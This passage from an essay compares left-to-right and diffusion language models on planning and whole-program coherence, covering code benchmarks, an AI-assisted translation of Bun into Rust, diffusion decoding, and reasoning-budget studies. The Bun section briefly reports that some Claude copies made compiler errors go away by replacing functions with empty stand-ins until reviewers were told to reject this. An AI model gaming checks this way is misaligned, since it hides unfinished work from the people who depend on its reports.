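| Dream-Coder-7B (diffusion) | 44.0 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 8.3 |
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 37.2 | 40.2 | 32.5 | 28.5 |

The left-to-right model was the best at 1,000 tokens and by far the worst at 8,000. In the second benchmark, RepoBench-C, models predict the next line of a file from code in that file and others in the project. Between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Llama's exact matches fell from 22.1 to 3.4 percent, while all three diffusion models improved slightly, to between 29 and 33 percent.

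Li and colleagues rightly warn that the four models have different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in) and that the result may not hold for left-to-right models in general. Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and Meta built it for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, which is about where its scores collapse. Left-to-right models with longer windows don't show the same collapse. DeepSeekCoder, for example, scored 74.4 percent at 4,000 tokens and 70.2 percent at 8,000 on the two-step task of Assogba and Ren when `value` came first. Li and colleagues tested newer left-to-right models, such as Qwen3-8B, on short programming problems but not on these two benchmarks.

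The same study also tested six open diffusion models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in existing software projects, and they fixed none. This is weak evidence about the effect of generation order, because the models are small and had no tools for exploring a project or running its tests.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

These experiments use small models and a few thousand tokens of code. In 2026, programmers began to use far larger left-to-right models on whole software systems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at once, and the Rust version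 passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days.

No single run of the model could hold the whole program, so every copy of Claude that translated a file followed the same two documents to keep the code consistent. The first was a guide to expressing each Zig pattern in Rust, which Claude wrote from a discussion of about three hours with Sumner. The second was a table of when each piece of memory should be freed, which other copies compiled by going through every data structure in the program. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

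For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two more looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at the end of this stage. The copies had not been allowed to run the compiler, and Sumner's decision to split the program into about 100 packages had created circular dependencies. Once Claude had resolved these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Bun's Rust code now has about 780,000 lines, so that is roughly one error per 50 lines.

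This looks like the kind of inconsistency that critics of left-to-right models predict, although separate copies had written the files and couldn't read each other's unfinished work. The errors were also easy to deal with, because a compiler reports where each one is. Sumner had them grouped by package and file and divided them among the 64 copies. Some copies "fixed" errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until he told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

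A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the new version also needed testing. Bun's test suite contains more than a million checks and is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the new version unchanged. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The reviewing copies caught other mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including one where the code freed memory that another library was still using. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

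Nineteen known faults got past all these checks, and Sumner's team has since fixed them. One involved a table of file names that grows in blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the original code but 64 in the translation, where a comment explained that a later stage would supply the real number. No later stage did. The limit on file names dropped from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The model had written an early line that depended on later work, and neither the compiler nor the tests detected that the work was missing.

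Sumner works for Anthropic and is describing an Anthropic product, but others have checked parts of his account. He writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been released, which supports this.

A left-to-right model can't change what it has already written within one call, but a coding agent can edit the file in a later call. For example, an agent that forgets an import on line 1 can learn about it from an error message and then add the line. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's activity from June 2026, with 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to language models, or about 59 calls per session. The agents ran a tool, such as a search or a test, almost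 as often as they called a model.

The Bun translation is good evidence that a system built on left-to-right models can keep names and dependencies consistent across hundreds of thousands of lines when it has a compiler and thorough tests. It is much weaker evidence that such a model can plan a program of that size, because the structure, most of the names and the behaviour of every part came from the original code.

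## Do models that write in any order handle the whole better?

The copies of Claude that translated Bun had a finished program to follow. A model writing a new program has to decide on its structure as it goes, and a left-to-right model has to start at line 1. A diffusion language model can start anywhere. For example, it can write line 40 of the shop function first and then choose the braces on line 1 to fit. Supporters of diffusion models argue that this freedom helps the models represent the whole output better.

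### Filling in the blanks

Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion. Training replaces some of the tokens in a finished text with blanks and has a network predict all the missing tokens at once. The network uses bidirectional attention, so its prediction for each blank can draw on the text on both sides. The loss includes only the predictions for the blanks.

The share of blanks varies from one training text to the next. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, draws a random number t between 0 and 1 for each text and blanks every token with probability

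1 − cos²(πt/2)

A t of 0.5 therefore blanks about half the tokens. If the line `totals = {}` is four tokens and the program blanks the first and last, the network receives `_ = { _`. If it then gives `totals` a probability of 0.7 and `}` a probability of 0.99, the loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.99, or about 0.37.

To write new text, the program puts a fixed number of blanks after the prompt and runs the network on all of them. It keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, leaves the other positions blank, and runs the network again. The example below fills in the four-token line one token per pass. The probabilities are invented, and at the last two positions the remaining 0.40 goes to square brackets.

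| Pass | Text so far | Likeliest token at each blank | Token kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_ _ _ _` | `totals` 0.50, `=` 0.97, `{` 0.60, `}` 0.60 | `=` |
| 2 | `_ = _ _` | `totals` 0.50, `{` 0.60, `}` 0.60 | `{` (a tie, so the program takes the left one) |
| 3 | `_ = { _` | `totals` 0.70, `}` 0.99 | `}` |
| 4 | `_ = { }` | `totals` 0.70 | `totals` |

The probability of the closing brace rises from 0.60 to 0.99 once the opening brace is filled in, and the name becomes a safer guess too. Each pass can use everything that earlier passes filled in, anywhere in the text.

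In the standard version, a token stays once the program has filled it in. Training only replaces tokens with blanks, and generation reverses this process, so it only replaces blanks with tokens. If pass 2 had produced `[`, the line would have ended up as `totals = []`, and no later pass could have changed it. Masked diffusion therefore fixes tokens permanently, just as left-to-right generation does, but in a different order. Its training also resembles teacher forcing, because every token the network sees is correct. Yang and colleagues' editing model differs in that it can erase tokens.

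### The order they choose

The papers on two open code models make the most direct case for planning. DiffuCoder comes from Apple and the University of Hong Kong, and Dream-Coder from the same university and Huawei. Both models did well in Huang's renaming test. In *DiffuCoder*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that refines the whole sequence in parallel can plan its content globally, and that this suits code because programmers move back and forth as they write. In *Dream-Coder 7B*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that their model learned in training to sketch the outline first for complex algorithms, go from left to right for simple completions, and mix the two with reasoning when the task is to understand existing code.

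Gong and colleagues also measured how far such models depart from left-to-right order. They used two scores, each equal to 1 for a left-to-right model. The first is the share of passes in which the new token directly continues the tokens filled just before it, and the second is the share in which it goes into one of the earliest remaining blanks. They gave the models 512 blanks and 512 passes, so each pass filled one token.

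Both scores were closer to 1 than to 0 for mathematics and for code. Models built by retraining a left-to-right model, such as DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, followed that order more closely than LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch. The models tend to write left to right because of where they are confident in the first pass. When only blanks followed the prompt, DiffuCoder's confidence was high for the positions right next to the prompt and dropped sharply after them, so a decoding program that keeps the most confident predictions starts at the left.

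The model filled blanks in a looser order for code than for mathematics, leaving some early ones open until late. The order also loosened when the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to between 1.0 and 1.2, which makes unlikely choices more common. At these higher temperatures, the model was much more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. Reinforcement learning loosened the order further, and the model then lost less accuracy when limited to half as many passes.

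Gong and colleagues suggest that DiffuCoder plans code more globally than mathematics, "much like a programmer jumping back and forth". That may be so, but the scores measure only where tokens go. A model might fill in a `return` near the end early on, or an outline of keywords and brackets, because nearly every function has them. Such tokens reveal little about how the function works. Better evidence of planning would be a model that fills in `totals[customer]` on line 40 early and then chooses the braces on line 1 because of it. Showing that would take an intervention, as in the studies of rhymes. The diffusion models of Trainin and colleagues came close to this behaviour on the small path-finding task, where they filled in the path from the goal backwards.

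On coding tests, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder do about as well as left-to-right models of their size before instruction training, and generally worse after it. Averaged over several tests, DiffuCoder scored 52.6 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder, a left-to-right model from Alibaba, scored 52.2. After instruction training, DiffuCoder scored 56.5 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder 67.3. Dream-Coder, which Xie and colleagues built from Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 21.4 percent of the recent contest problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 19.3 percent for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-Coder. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Dream-Coder solved 82.9 percent and Qwen2.5-Coder 88.4.

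### Two comparisons from 2026

Published models differ in size, data and training, so it is hard to tell what effect the order of writing has. In March 2026 Vicentino trained a left-to-right and a masked diffusion transformer on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, with the same number of layers and 20,000 training steps each. But the diffusion model was larger, with 162.7 million parameters to the left-to-right model's 123.6 million. It took 113 minutes to train, and the left-to-right model took 108. The left-to-right model reached its best validation loss at step 14,000 and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped.

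Vicentino then generated 1,000 stories with each model. Of the left-to-right model's stories, 99.8 percent began with "Once", and only 3.3 percent opened with five words that no other story shared, compared with 93.4 percent of the diffusion model's. Vicentino attributes the difference to the order of writing. A left-to-right model that begins with "Once upon a time" has limited what can follow, whereas a diffusion model can write the middle of a story before its beginning.

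I doubt that the more varied openings count in favour of diffusion. In the rest of the text the two models were nearly equally varied, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.297 for the diffusion model and 0.275 for the other. The variety in the openings seems to come from texts that start partway through a story. One sample starts "Mom asks", in the middle of a scene, and another runs through the end of one story before reaching "Once upon a time". A children's story normally has a beginning, and a model with a good view of the whole would put it at the start. The diffusion model also ran with a penalty on repeated words and a higher starting temperature, both of which add variety. The study used only one random seed, and Vicentino reports more grammatical slips in the diffusion model's texts.

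Bertolani and colleagues compared much larger open models in June 2026. They ran five diffusion models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and two left-to-right Qwen3 models on eight tests, and reported each diffusion model's score at its best settings. One of the diffusion models, Dream, is a general-purpose relative of Dream-Coder. Two others, Fast-dLLM and LLaDA-1.5, generated text in blocks from left to right and used diffusion only inside each block.

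| Test | Best Qwen3 model | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.4 | 83.4 (Fast-dLLM) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.0 | 69.5 (Fast-dLLM) |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.8 | 57.0 (Dream) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8 | 71.7 (Dream) |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU) | 78.4 | 76.0 (Dream) |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75.0 | 73.8 (Dream) |
| English–German translation | 58.2 | 54.9 (LLaDA-1.5) |
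| Sudoku | 8.0 | 75.0 (Dream) |

The left-to-right models lead on seven tests, mostly by a few points, and lose the eighth, Sudoku, by a huge margin. The clues often don't determine the first empty cell in a Sudoku grid, so a model that can start with an easier cell has an advantage. Order also matters among the diffusion models. Dream and LLaDA, the two models free to fill in any position, solved 75 and 46 percent of the puzzles, but Fast-dLLM solved 1 percent. The results depend a lot on the set-up. In another 2026 experiment, by St Sauver, the same LLaDA model never got above 12 percent on puzzles with a grid of only four by four. Yang and colleagues found that left-to-right models can learn Sudoku if their training shows which cells to fill first.

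Dream's good scores took a lot of computation. It used about 23,700 trillion arithmetic operations to answer a GSM8K problem, compared with about 19 trillion for Qwen3-8B. A left-to-right model computes the hidden states of the earlier text once and reuses them. Dream recomputed its whole text in each of about a thousand passes, one for every blank, including blanks the answer didn't need.

Filling several blanks per pass would save most of this work but lowers quality. With 1,024 blanks, Dream and LLaDA did badly at mathematics and code with few passes and kept improving up to one token per pass. Even inside short blocks, accuracy on the two programming tests rose almost in proportion to the number of passes, while mathematics gained less beyond one pass for every four tokens. When Bertolani and colleagues increased blanks and passes together, scores on reasoning and code levelled off or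 fell beyond 256 to 512 tokens, except that Dream continued to improve on HumanEval. Translation got steadily worse and collapsed at the largest sizes.

### Tokens that don't fit together

Writing several tokens per pass causes errors because the network gives each blank its own probabilities and the program chooses the tokens separately. In pass 2 of the example, the last two blanks each have a probability of 0.60 for a brace and 0.40 for a square bracket. The network may have learned that the two must match, but if the program samples both in the same pass, it gets `{]` or `[}` with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent.

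Taking the most likely token at each position doesn't solve this. Suppose a sentence should name a city, and the right probabilities are 0.4 for New York, 0.3 for San Diego and 0.3 for San Jose. "San" is the most likely first word, at 0.6, and "York" is the most likely second word, at 0.4, so the program writes "San York".

Hersche, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, give a real case from Dream-Coder, whose top prediction in the first pass was the word "problem" at a place where the code needed "(list". The right token was among its three likeliest guesses. They also counted how often an automatic checker found no usable code in the answers to HumanEval problems:

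| Tokens written per pass | Dream-Coder | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 38% | 13% |
| 8 | 70% | 16% |

Their remedy adds a small left-to-right model with 0.6 billion parameters. The diffusion model still predicts every blank, but the small model chooses the tokens for one block of 2 to 8 neighbouring positions, in order, taking into account the tokens already chosen. It uses the diffusion model's full list of probabilities for each position, because the right combination can include a token that ranks low on its own. The blocks can still be filled in any order. On its own the small model solved only 35 percent of HumanEval problems, so the system's programming ability comes mainly from the diffusion model. When the researchers let the number of new tokens per pass vary with the models' confidence, the system kept Dream-Coder's accuracy at twice the speed.

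The method also worked for filling gaps in the middle of existing programs. A related diffusion model filled 62.5 percent of the gaps correctly when it wrote one token at a time and 53.1 percent when it wrote two. With the small model's help, it still filled 62.5 percent while writing 1.3 tokens per pass, which is a small speed-up. The best left-to-right model of similar size filled 59.3 percent. These results support using diffusion to fill gaps, where the text on the right already exists.

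The remedy covers only adjacent tokens. Hersche and colleagues consider distant tokens nearly independent, which is often true, but not for the names in a program. If a diffusion model fills in the same variable's name on lines 1 and 40 in one pass, it may write `totals` on one line and `sums` on the other. A left-to-right model has already written line 1 when it reaches line 40, so it can reuse the name.

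### Blocks from left to right

Many recent systems deliberately restore some left-to-right order. In block diffusion, a model divides the text into blocks of, say, 4 to 32 tokens and writes the blocks from left to right, using masked diffusion inside each one. This lets it reuse its work on finished blocks and stop at any length. But the model no longer has a view of the whole text. It can't begin with line 40 of the shop function or change a block after moving on to the next. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this shortsightedness in *Diffusion In Diffusion* and want to restore the global view.

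The figures they start from show why developers accepted it. They compare small models by perplexity, which measures how well GPT-2 Large can predict the models' texts. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity of its texts |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, any order | 46.8 |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 33.4 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 30.4 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 25.7 |
| Left-to-right model | 14.1 |

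The closer a model comes to writing left to right, the more fluent its text is by this measure.

The method of Ma and colleagues drafts text in blocks of 4 tokens and then revises it. The program records the probability the model gave each token when choosing it, then blanks the tokens with the lowest probabilities. The model refills these gaps while seeing the rest of the 1,024-token text. Rescoring the tokens after the draft was complete worked less well because the model tended to give its own mistakes high probabilities. To teach one network both drafting and revising, the researchers trained it on small blocks for 90 percent of the examples and on whole texts for the rest.

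Revision lowered perplexity from 27.4 to 21.9 and took about 50% more passes. The model does revise its text, since it replaces tokens it had already written, but it is unclear whether this improves the text as a whole. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to repaired long-range inconsistencies, but fixing a clumsy phrase also lowers perplexity, and the test did not measure long-range consistency separately. The left-to-right model still scored far better without any revision.

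### Between fixed order and free order

*Set Diffusion* (Arriola and Kuleshov, 2026) makes the order of generation adjustable. Each position has a period during which the model may reveal its token, and these periods start one after another along the text. If each period lasts for the whole process, any position can come first. If the periods are too short to overlap, the model writes left to right. Between these extremes, it writes inside a window that slides along the text, and it can skip a hard token and return to it a few steps later.

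On GSM8K, the most accurate version used the narrowest window, with at most 8 positions open at once. It solved 66.4 percent of problems, compared with 63.9 percent with 16 positions and 61.9 percent with 32. The best block diffusion model solved 63.5 percent, and an ordinary left-to-right transformer solved 75.7 percent. The left-to-right model was also slightly faster than all of them, though the diffusion models ran one pass per token and could have been faster with fewer passes.

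Masked diffusion, which can write in any order, did best at filling in missing sentences in a five-sentence story. Arriola and Kuleshov scored each model on how many of the original words it reproduced. With one sentence missing, masked diffusion scored 14.5, set diffusion 11.6, block diffusion 9.2 and the left-to-right model 8.2. The comparison somewhat overstates the left-to-right model's weakness, because it wasn't trained to fill gaps, as coding models normally are.

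To train their model efficiently, Arriola and Kuleshov rearrange the tokens of each text into the order in which the model will generate them, then run an ordinary causal transformer over them. The model still predicts the next token, but in this new order, which the chain rule allows.

*Autoregressive Models Rival Diffusion Models at Any-Order Generation* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar design from the opposite direction, by retraining left-to-right Llama models to write in any order. The method divides the positions of a text into groups and trains the model to predict each group from all the groups before it. The model has to know which positions to fill, so it keeps two sets of hidden states. One holds the content of the tokens so far, and the other holds only a position and is used to predict the token there. Training starts with single tokens in the usual order, moves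 to groups of up to 4 neighbouring tokens, and ends with groups from anywhere in the text. Skipping the two easier stages lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on several tests.

The retrained model with 8 billion parameters did better than the diffusion models on most of the tests, though one diffusion model remained ahead at filling in stories. But it did much worse than the Llama model it came from on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where it scored 19.4 percent and Llama scored 52.1. The two diffusion models scored 18.3 and 18.5. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to limited training data, since they used only 2 billion tokens and the score rose from 16.2 to 22.5 percent as they went from 1.5 to 2.5 billion. More data evidently helps, but the model started out with Llama's knowledge, so the experiment so far shows that learning to write in any order damaged it. A rise to 22.5 percent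 is weak evidence that more data would bring a full recovery.

### A plan from a left-to-right model

If diffusion models planned globally, an outline from another model should be of little use to them. St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, tested this with LLaDA. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a left-to-right model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem without being given the answer, and St Sauver placed the plan in LLaDA's prompt. Llama 3.1, a left-to-right model of the same size, got the same plans. These are the percentages of problems solved:

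| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

St Sauver's explanation is that diffusion models have a coordination problem. In the first pass, a left-to-right model predicts only one token, while a diffusion model has to predict positions 50 and 500 together, with only blanks between them. A plan gives the predictions at all positions a common guide. LLaDA's attention fits this account. In the first pass, 43 percent of the attention from the blanks went to the plan, although the plan made up only 24 percent of the text, and this excess disappeared as the model filled in the answer.

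The plan also has to come from a stronger model. Plans by Llama 3.1 lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score to 74.0 percent, and LLaDA's own plans left it at 74.9 percent, no different from its score without a plan. A plan with a wrong approach lowered it to 59.3 percent. So LLaDA follows a plan, good or bad, but can't write a useful one for itself.

Some of the gain comes from getting plans from a source that is better at math. St Sauver points out that plans with the right approach but altered numbers gave 74.5 percent, about the same as no plan, and concludes that LLaDA uses the strategy and ignores the values. The figure suggests the opposite to me. If the strategy alone produced the improvement, these plans should have kept most of it, and they kept none. Llama also gained as much as LLaDA on Countdown and MATH500, so on those benchmarks the plans had no special benefit for diffusion.

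Part of LLaDA's larger gain on GSM8K comes from its lower starting point. To check this, St Sauver ran a compressed version of Llama that began at 73.2 percent. With plans it reached 80.3 percent, well below LLaDA's 87.2, although the compression made about 5 percent of its answers repetitive. The evidence for a coordination problem is therefore decent for school mathematics and perhaps for short programs. This evidence counts against the claim that predicting every position at once amounts to having a plan.

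### The best models late in 2026

Companies sell diffusion models mainly for their speed. The strongest on the market is probably Mercury 2.5 from Inception Labs. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, the company reports a speed of 1,107 tokens per second on widely available Nvidia chips and rates the model's quality as comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those are cheap left-to-right models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have much stronger ones. St Sauver notes that left-to-right models of similar quality have exceeded 1,000 tokens per second only on specialised chips.

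Google has both an open diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, and an ordinary left-to-right model, Gemma 4. Particle.news' *Mercury 2 Tops Google's DiffusionGemma in Race for Faster Language Models* (June 2026) reported that DiffusionGemma scored 69.1 percent on that year's AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and that Google's guidance for developers described its quality as lower than Gemma 4's. Mercury 2, the predecessor of Mercury 2.5, scored 90 percent by Inception Labs' own account.

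The best diffusion models trail the best left-to-right models by a wide margin, but this doesn't isolate the effect of writing order, because developers have put far more money and computing power into left-to-right models. Inception Labs believes that Mercury 2.5 is the largest diffusion language model anyone has trained. Bertolani and colleagues compared open models of similar size and found that the gap was a few points on most tests.

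## Can a left-to-right model plan first and revise afterwards?

St Sauver's plans for LLaDA came from a left-to-right model, and such a model can also write a plan for itself. When it does, it makes decisions about its answer before writing the answer's first token.

Wyatt and colleagues give the example of a language model asked how many words its response contains. It will almost always miscount, because it has to state the number before it has finished the sentence. If it can draft out of sight first, it can write "My answer has five words", count the words, and correct the number if necessary.

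The model generates every token of the answer, including the first, with the whole draft in its context. For the shop function, the draft might contain "look the total up by name at the end, so use a dictionary", which makes the braces on line 1 easy to predict. A mistake in the draft need not spoil the answer, because the model can correct it later in the draft and include only the corrected version in the answer.

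The model still writes the draft from left to right and can't delete any of it, so it still makes early commitments, but it makes them in the draft, where they do less damage. It must also have learned to write drafts that help.

Wyatt and colleagues sort the alternatives to next-token prediction into five families: multi-token prediction, methods that plan and then generate, reasoning in continuous vectors, methods such as diffusion that refine the whole output over several rounds, and non-transformer architectures. They excluded work that only changes the prompt, including the simplest remedy, asking an ordinary model for an outline.

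### Outlines for long documents

In *LongEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 166 research papers, encyclopedia articles and blog posts of more than 2,000 words. A language model summarised each section in four or five sentences, and the summaries served as the plan. Other models then wrote each text from its plan, either in one go or section by section. When asked for a single text of a set length, models fell further short as the length grew, especially beyond 1,000 words. Writing by section avoids this problem because each request is for a short text.

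Both methods gave the models the plan, which came from a finished article written by a person. The comparison therefore tests whether models write better in pieces, not whether they can make a good plan.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compared seven procedures using one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three had no outline: a single request, a request to think step by step, and two rounds of self-criticism and revision. The other four wrote outlines in various formats. No procedure did best at every length (single chapters, groups of chapters and whole books), and the procedures with the best outlines didn't reliably produce the best text. This is weak evidence, because the procedures outlined existing texts instead of planning new ones, the same model judged the results, and the test of the finished writing covered only a handful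 of samples.

A plan can also be too short to help. When St Sauver varied the length of the plans for LLaDA, 25 tokens were enough to raise its score on school mathematics by 3.9 points. On Countdown, plans of 25 and 50 tokens lowered the score slightly, but increasing the length from 50 to 100 tokens raised it by 14.5 points. This is probably because a Countdown plan needs to specify which numbers to combine, and a general hint about strategy only lowers the score.

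### Learning to backtrack

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, notice a problem and start again. They learn much of this through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own text instead of on correct text from elsewhere. In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The program then calculates each attempt's advantage:

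Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. The training signal for an early token therefore depends on how the attempt ended, whereas under teacher forcing it depends on whether the token matched the training text. The model can't learn this way until some of its attempts succeed by chance.

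Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested whether backtracking is worth the computation it uses. They trained small transformers from scratch on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. One model learned from records of a systematic search, including dead ends, and wrote one long search for each puzzle. Another learned only from correct solutions and wrote many short answers, succeeding if any was right. The researchers compared the two at equal computation.

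The backtracking model did worse than the model that answered directly on Countdown, but better on Sudoku, where the search goes much deeper. On Countdown it had learned to imitate the search in its training data, which solved only 57 percent of the puzzles, and making the model larger didn't help. The long written searches also gave it no practice at working out a step internally. When the researchers cut one step from the written search, the model did about as well as the one that answered directly.

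After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the backtracking model solved nearly 70 percent of the Countdown test puzzles, more than the search it had learned from. The direct model also improved, solving 82 of 200 on its first try, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a left-to-right model to search better than its examples did. However, these models had only 17 million parameters, and the scoring relied on a perfect checker to pick out the right answers.

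### Thinking at an equal token budget

A chain of thought takes tokens that the model could use for something else, so a fair test holds the total number of tokens fixed. Ma, He and colleagues ran such a test on an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025). To switch off thinking, they filled in the thinking part of the reply with a sentence saying it was finished, and the model went straight to its solution. With or without thinking, they forced the model to give a final answer when it reached the token limit.

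With a limit of 700 tokens on problems from AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3 percent without thinking and 28.9 percent with it. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on the mathematics tests when the model had one attempt. When it had two or more attempts and needed only one correct answer, skipping the thinking was still better at that limit. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, thinking gave better results even at low limits when the model had one attempt.

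The version without thinking still wrote out its solution step by step before the final answer. The study therefore compares a long, exploratory draft with a short, orderly one, and it doesn't show that a model does as well with no intermediate text. On some tasks described in earlier sections, such as adding a long list of numbers or finding the parity of a digit count, models without intermediate text did little better than guessing or failed after a few steps.

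Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, explain most of the loss at low limits. The reasoning and the answer share one allowance, so long reasoning can use it up before the answer arrives. If F is the share of chains of thought that finish within the limit, the accuracy with thinking is

F × (accuracy when finished) + (1 − F) × (accuracy when cut off)

With thinking on and a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4 percent of its reasoning chains on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 99.0 percent on those problems and 31.8 percent on the rest, or 56.9 percent overall, compared with 93.1 percent with thinking off. The 99.0 percent figure makes thinking look better than it is, because short chains probably belong to easy problems. Thinking caught up only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 with thinking off.

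Giving the reasoning and the answer separate token limits recovers some of the loss. Nie and colleagues let the model reason for up to 4,096 tokens on problems it hadn't finished when answering directly. If the reasoning finished, they used its answer, and if the limit cut it off, they passed the unfinished reasoning to a separate call that wrote the answer. This method scored 74.0 percent on 500 competition problems, compared with 71.0 percent for ordinary thinking, where the reasoning and answer shared a limit of 4,096 tokens.

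Most problems in these tests can be handled with a short solution. *Sanzaru* (2026) used a game in which teams of models with different information have to deal with a simulated bomb, and ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through the same 216 episodes at three settings. The teams succeeded in 20.4 percent of episodes without thinking, 30.6 percent with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7 percent with no cap. In the harder episodes, where several actions have to remain correct as the bomb changes, success rose from 8.3 to 50.0 percent. The capped version ran out of time less often but took more wrong actions, 109 against 97. The settings used different numbers of tokens, so the result shows how much more thinking can help, but not whether using the same tokens in another way would have helped more.

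### A plan made of numbers

A model can also plan without writing words. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-LDM, a system that pauses before it continues a text and forms a plan as a list of 768 numbers. The list is an embedding, which encodes the meaning of a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

In training, the program splits each text at a random point and converts the second part into its embedding, z. It adds random noise ε:

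zₜ = αₜ z + σₜ ε, where αₜ² + σₜ² = 1

During training, the network takes the first part of the text and the noisy vector as input, and learns both to remove the noise and to predict the tokens of the second part. During generation there is no second part, so the network starts from pure noise and removes it over about 50 steps, guided by the text so far. Each step can change the whole plan. The finished plan then goes into GPT-2 Large, the left-to-right model inside the system, which writes the continuation one token at a time.

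The plan mainly affects what the text is about. In one test, the text began with a visit to a carnival and continued with a child winning a fish. Giving the model the embedding of that continuation caused the largest increases in probability for words such as "ring toss" and "gold fish".

Lovelace and colleagues compared STAR-LDM, which has 0.96 billion parameters, with published GPT-2 and Pythia models of 0.77 to 1.5 billion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged short endings to 200 stories. It preferred STAR-LDM's endings to those of GPT-2 XL, the largest baseline, more than 70 percent of the time on both coherence and common sense. On a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, STAR-LDM scored 94.6 and GPT-2 XL 86.6. The baselines are old and were not trained on the 16 billion tokens of web text used to train STAR-LDM, which could explain part of the second result in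 particular.

On eight multiple-choice tests, STAR-LDM averaged 47.6 percent and the best model of similar size averaged 46.7. Compared with GPT-2 Large, it did far better on CommonsenseQA (49.8 against 36.6) and worse on HellaSwag (39.0 against 42.9). These scores are weak evidence about planning, because the system didn't form a plan for any of the tests. The program encoded each candidate answer as a vector, and the network scored how plausible it was.

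With 15 to 20 planning steps instead of 50, STAR-LDM kept most of the benefit and took about as long as GPT-2 XL. The plan's limited range and detail are a more serious problem than the delay. In the experiments, the model planned at most about 100 tokens ahead, and a vector that captures the gist of a passage is unlikely to determine whether line 1 of a function needs braces or brackets.

### Looking ahead before each token

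In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) give a model extra computation at chosen points in a text. At each point, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were the next token, and repeats this several times without choosing any words. Training requires each of these extra states to predict one of the coming tokens. The states can all attend to one another, so information about the third token ahead can change the prediction for the first before the model samples it.

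Suppose the first empty cell of a small Sudoku could hold 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row can hold only 3. An ordinary model has to fill the first cell immediately. A model with the extra states can first work out the later cell, rule out 3 for the first, and then write 1. Multi-token prediction also trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, but it usually drops the extra predictions when the model writes, whereas here the model keeps doing the extra work as it writes.

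The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four tasks. One baseline used ordinary next-token prediction, and another inserted the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens before the answer so that the network could do more computation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
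| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
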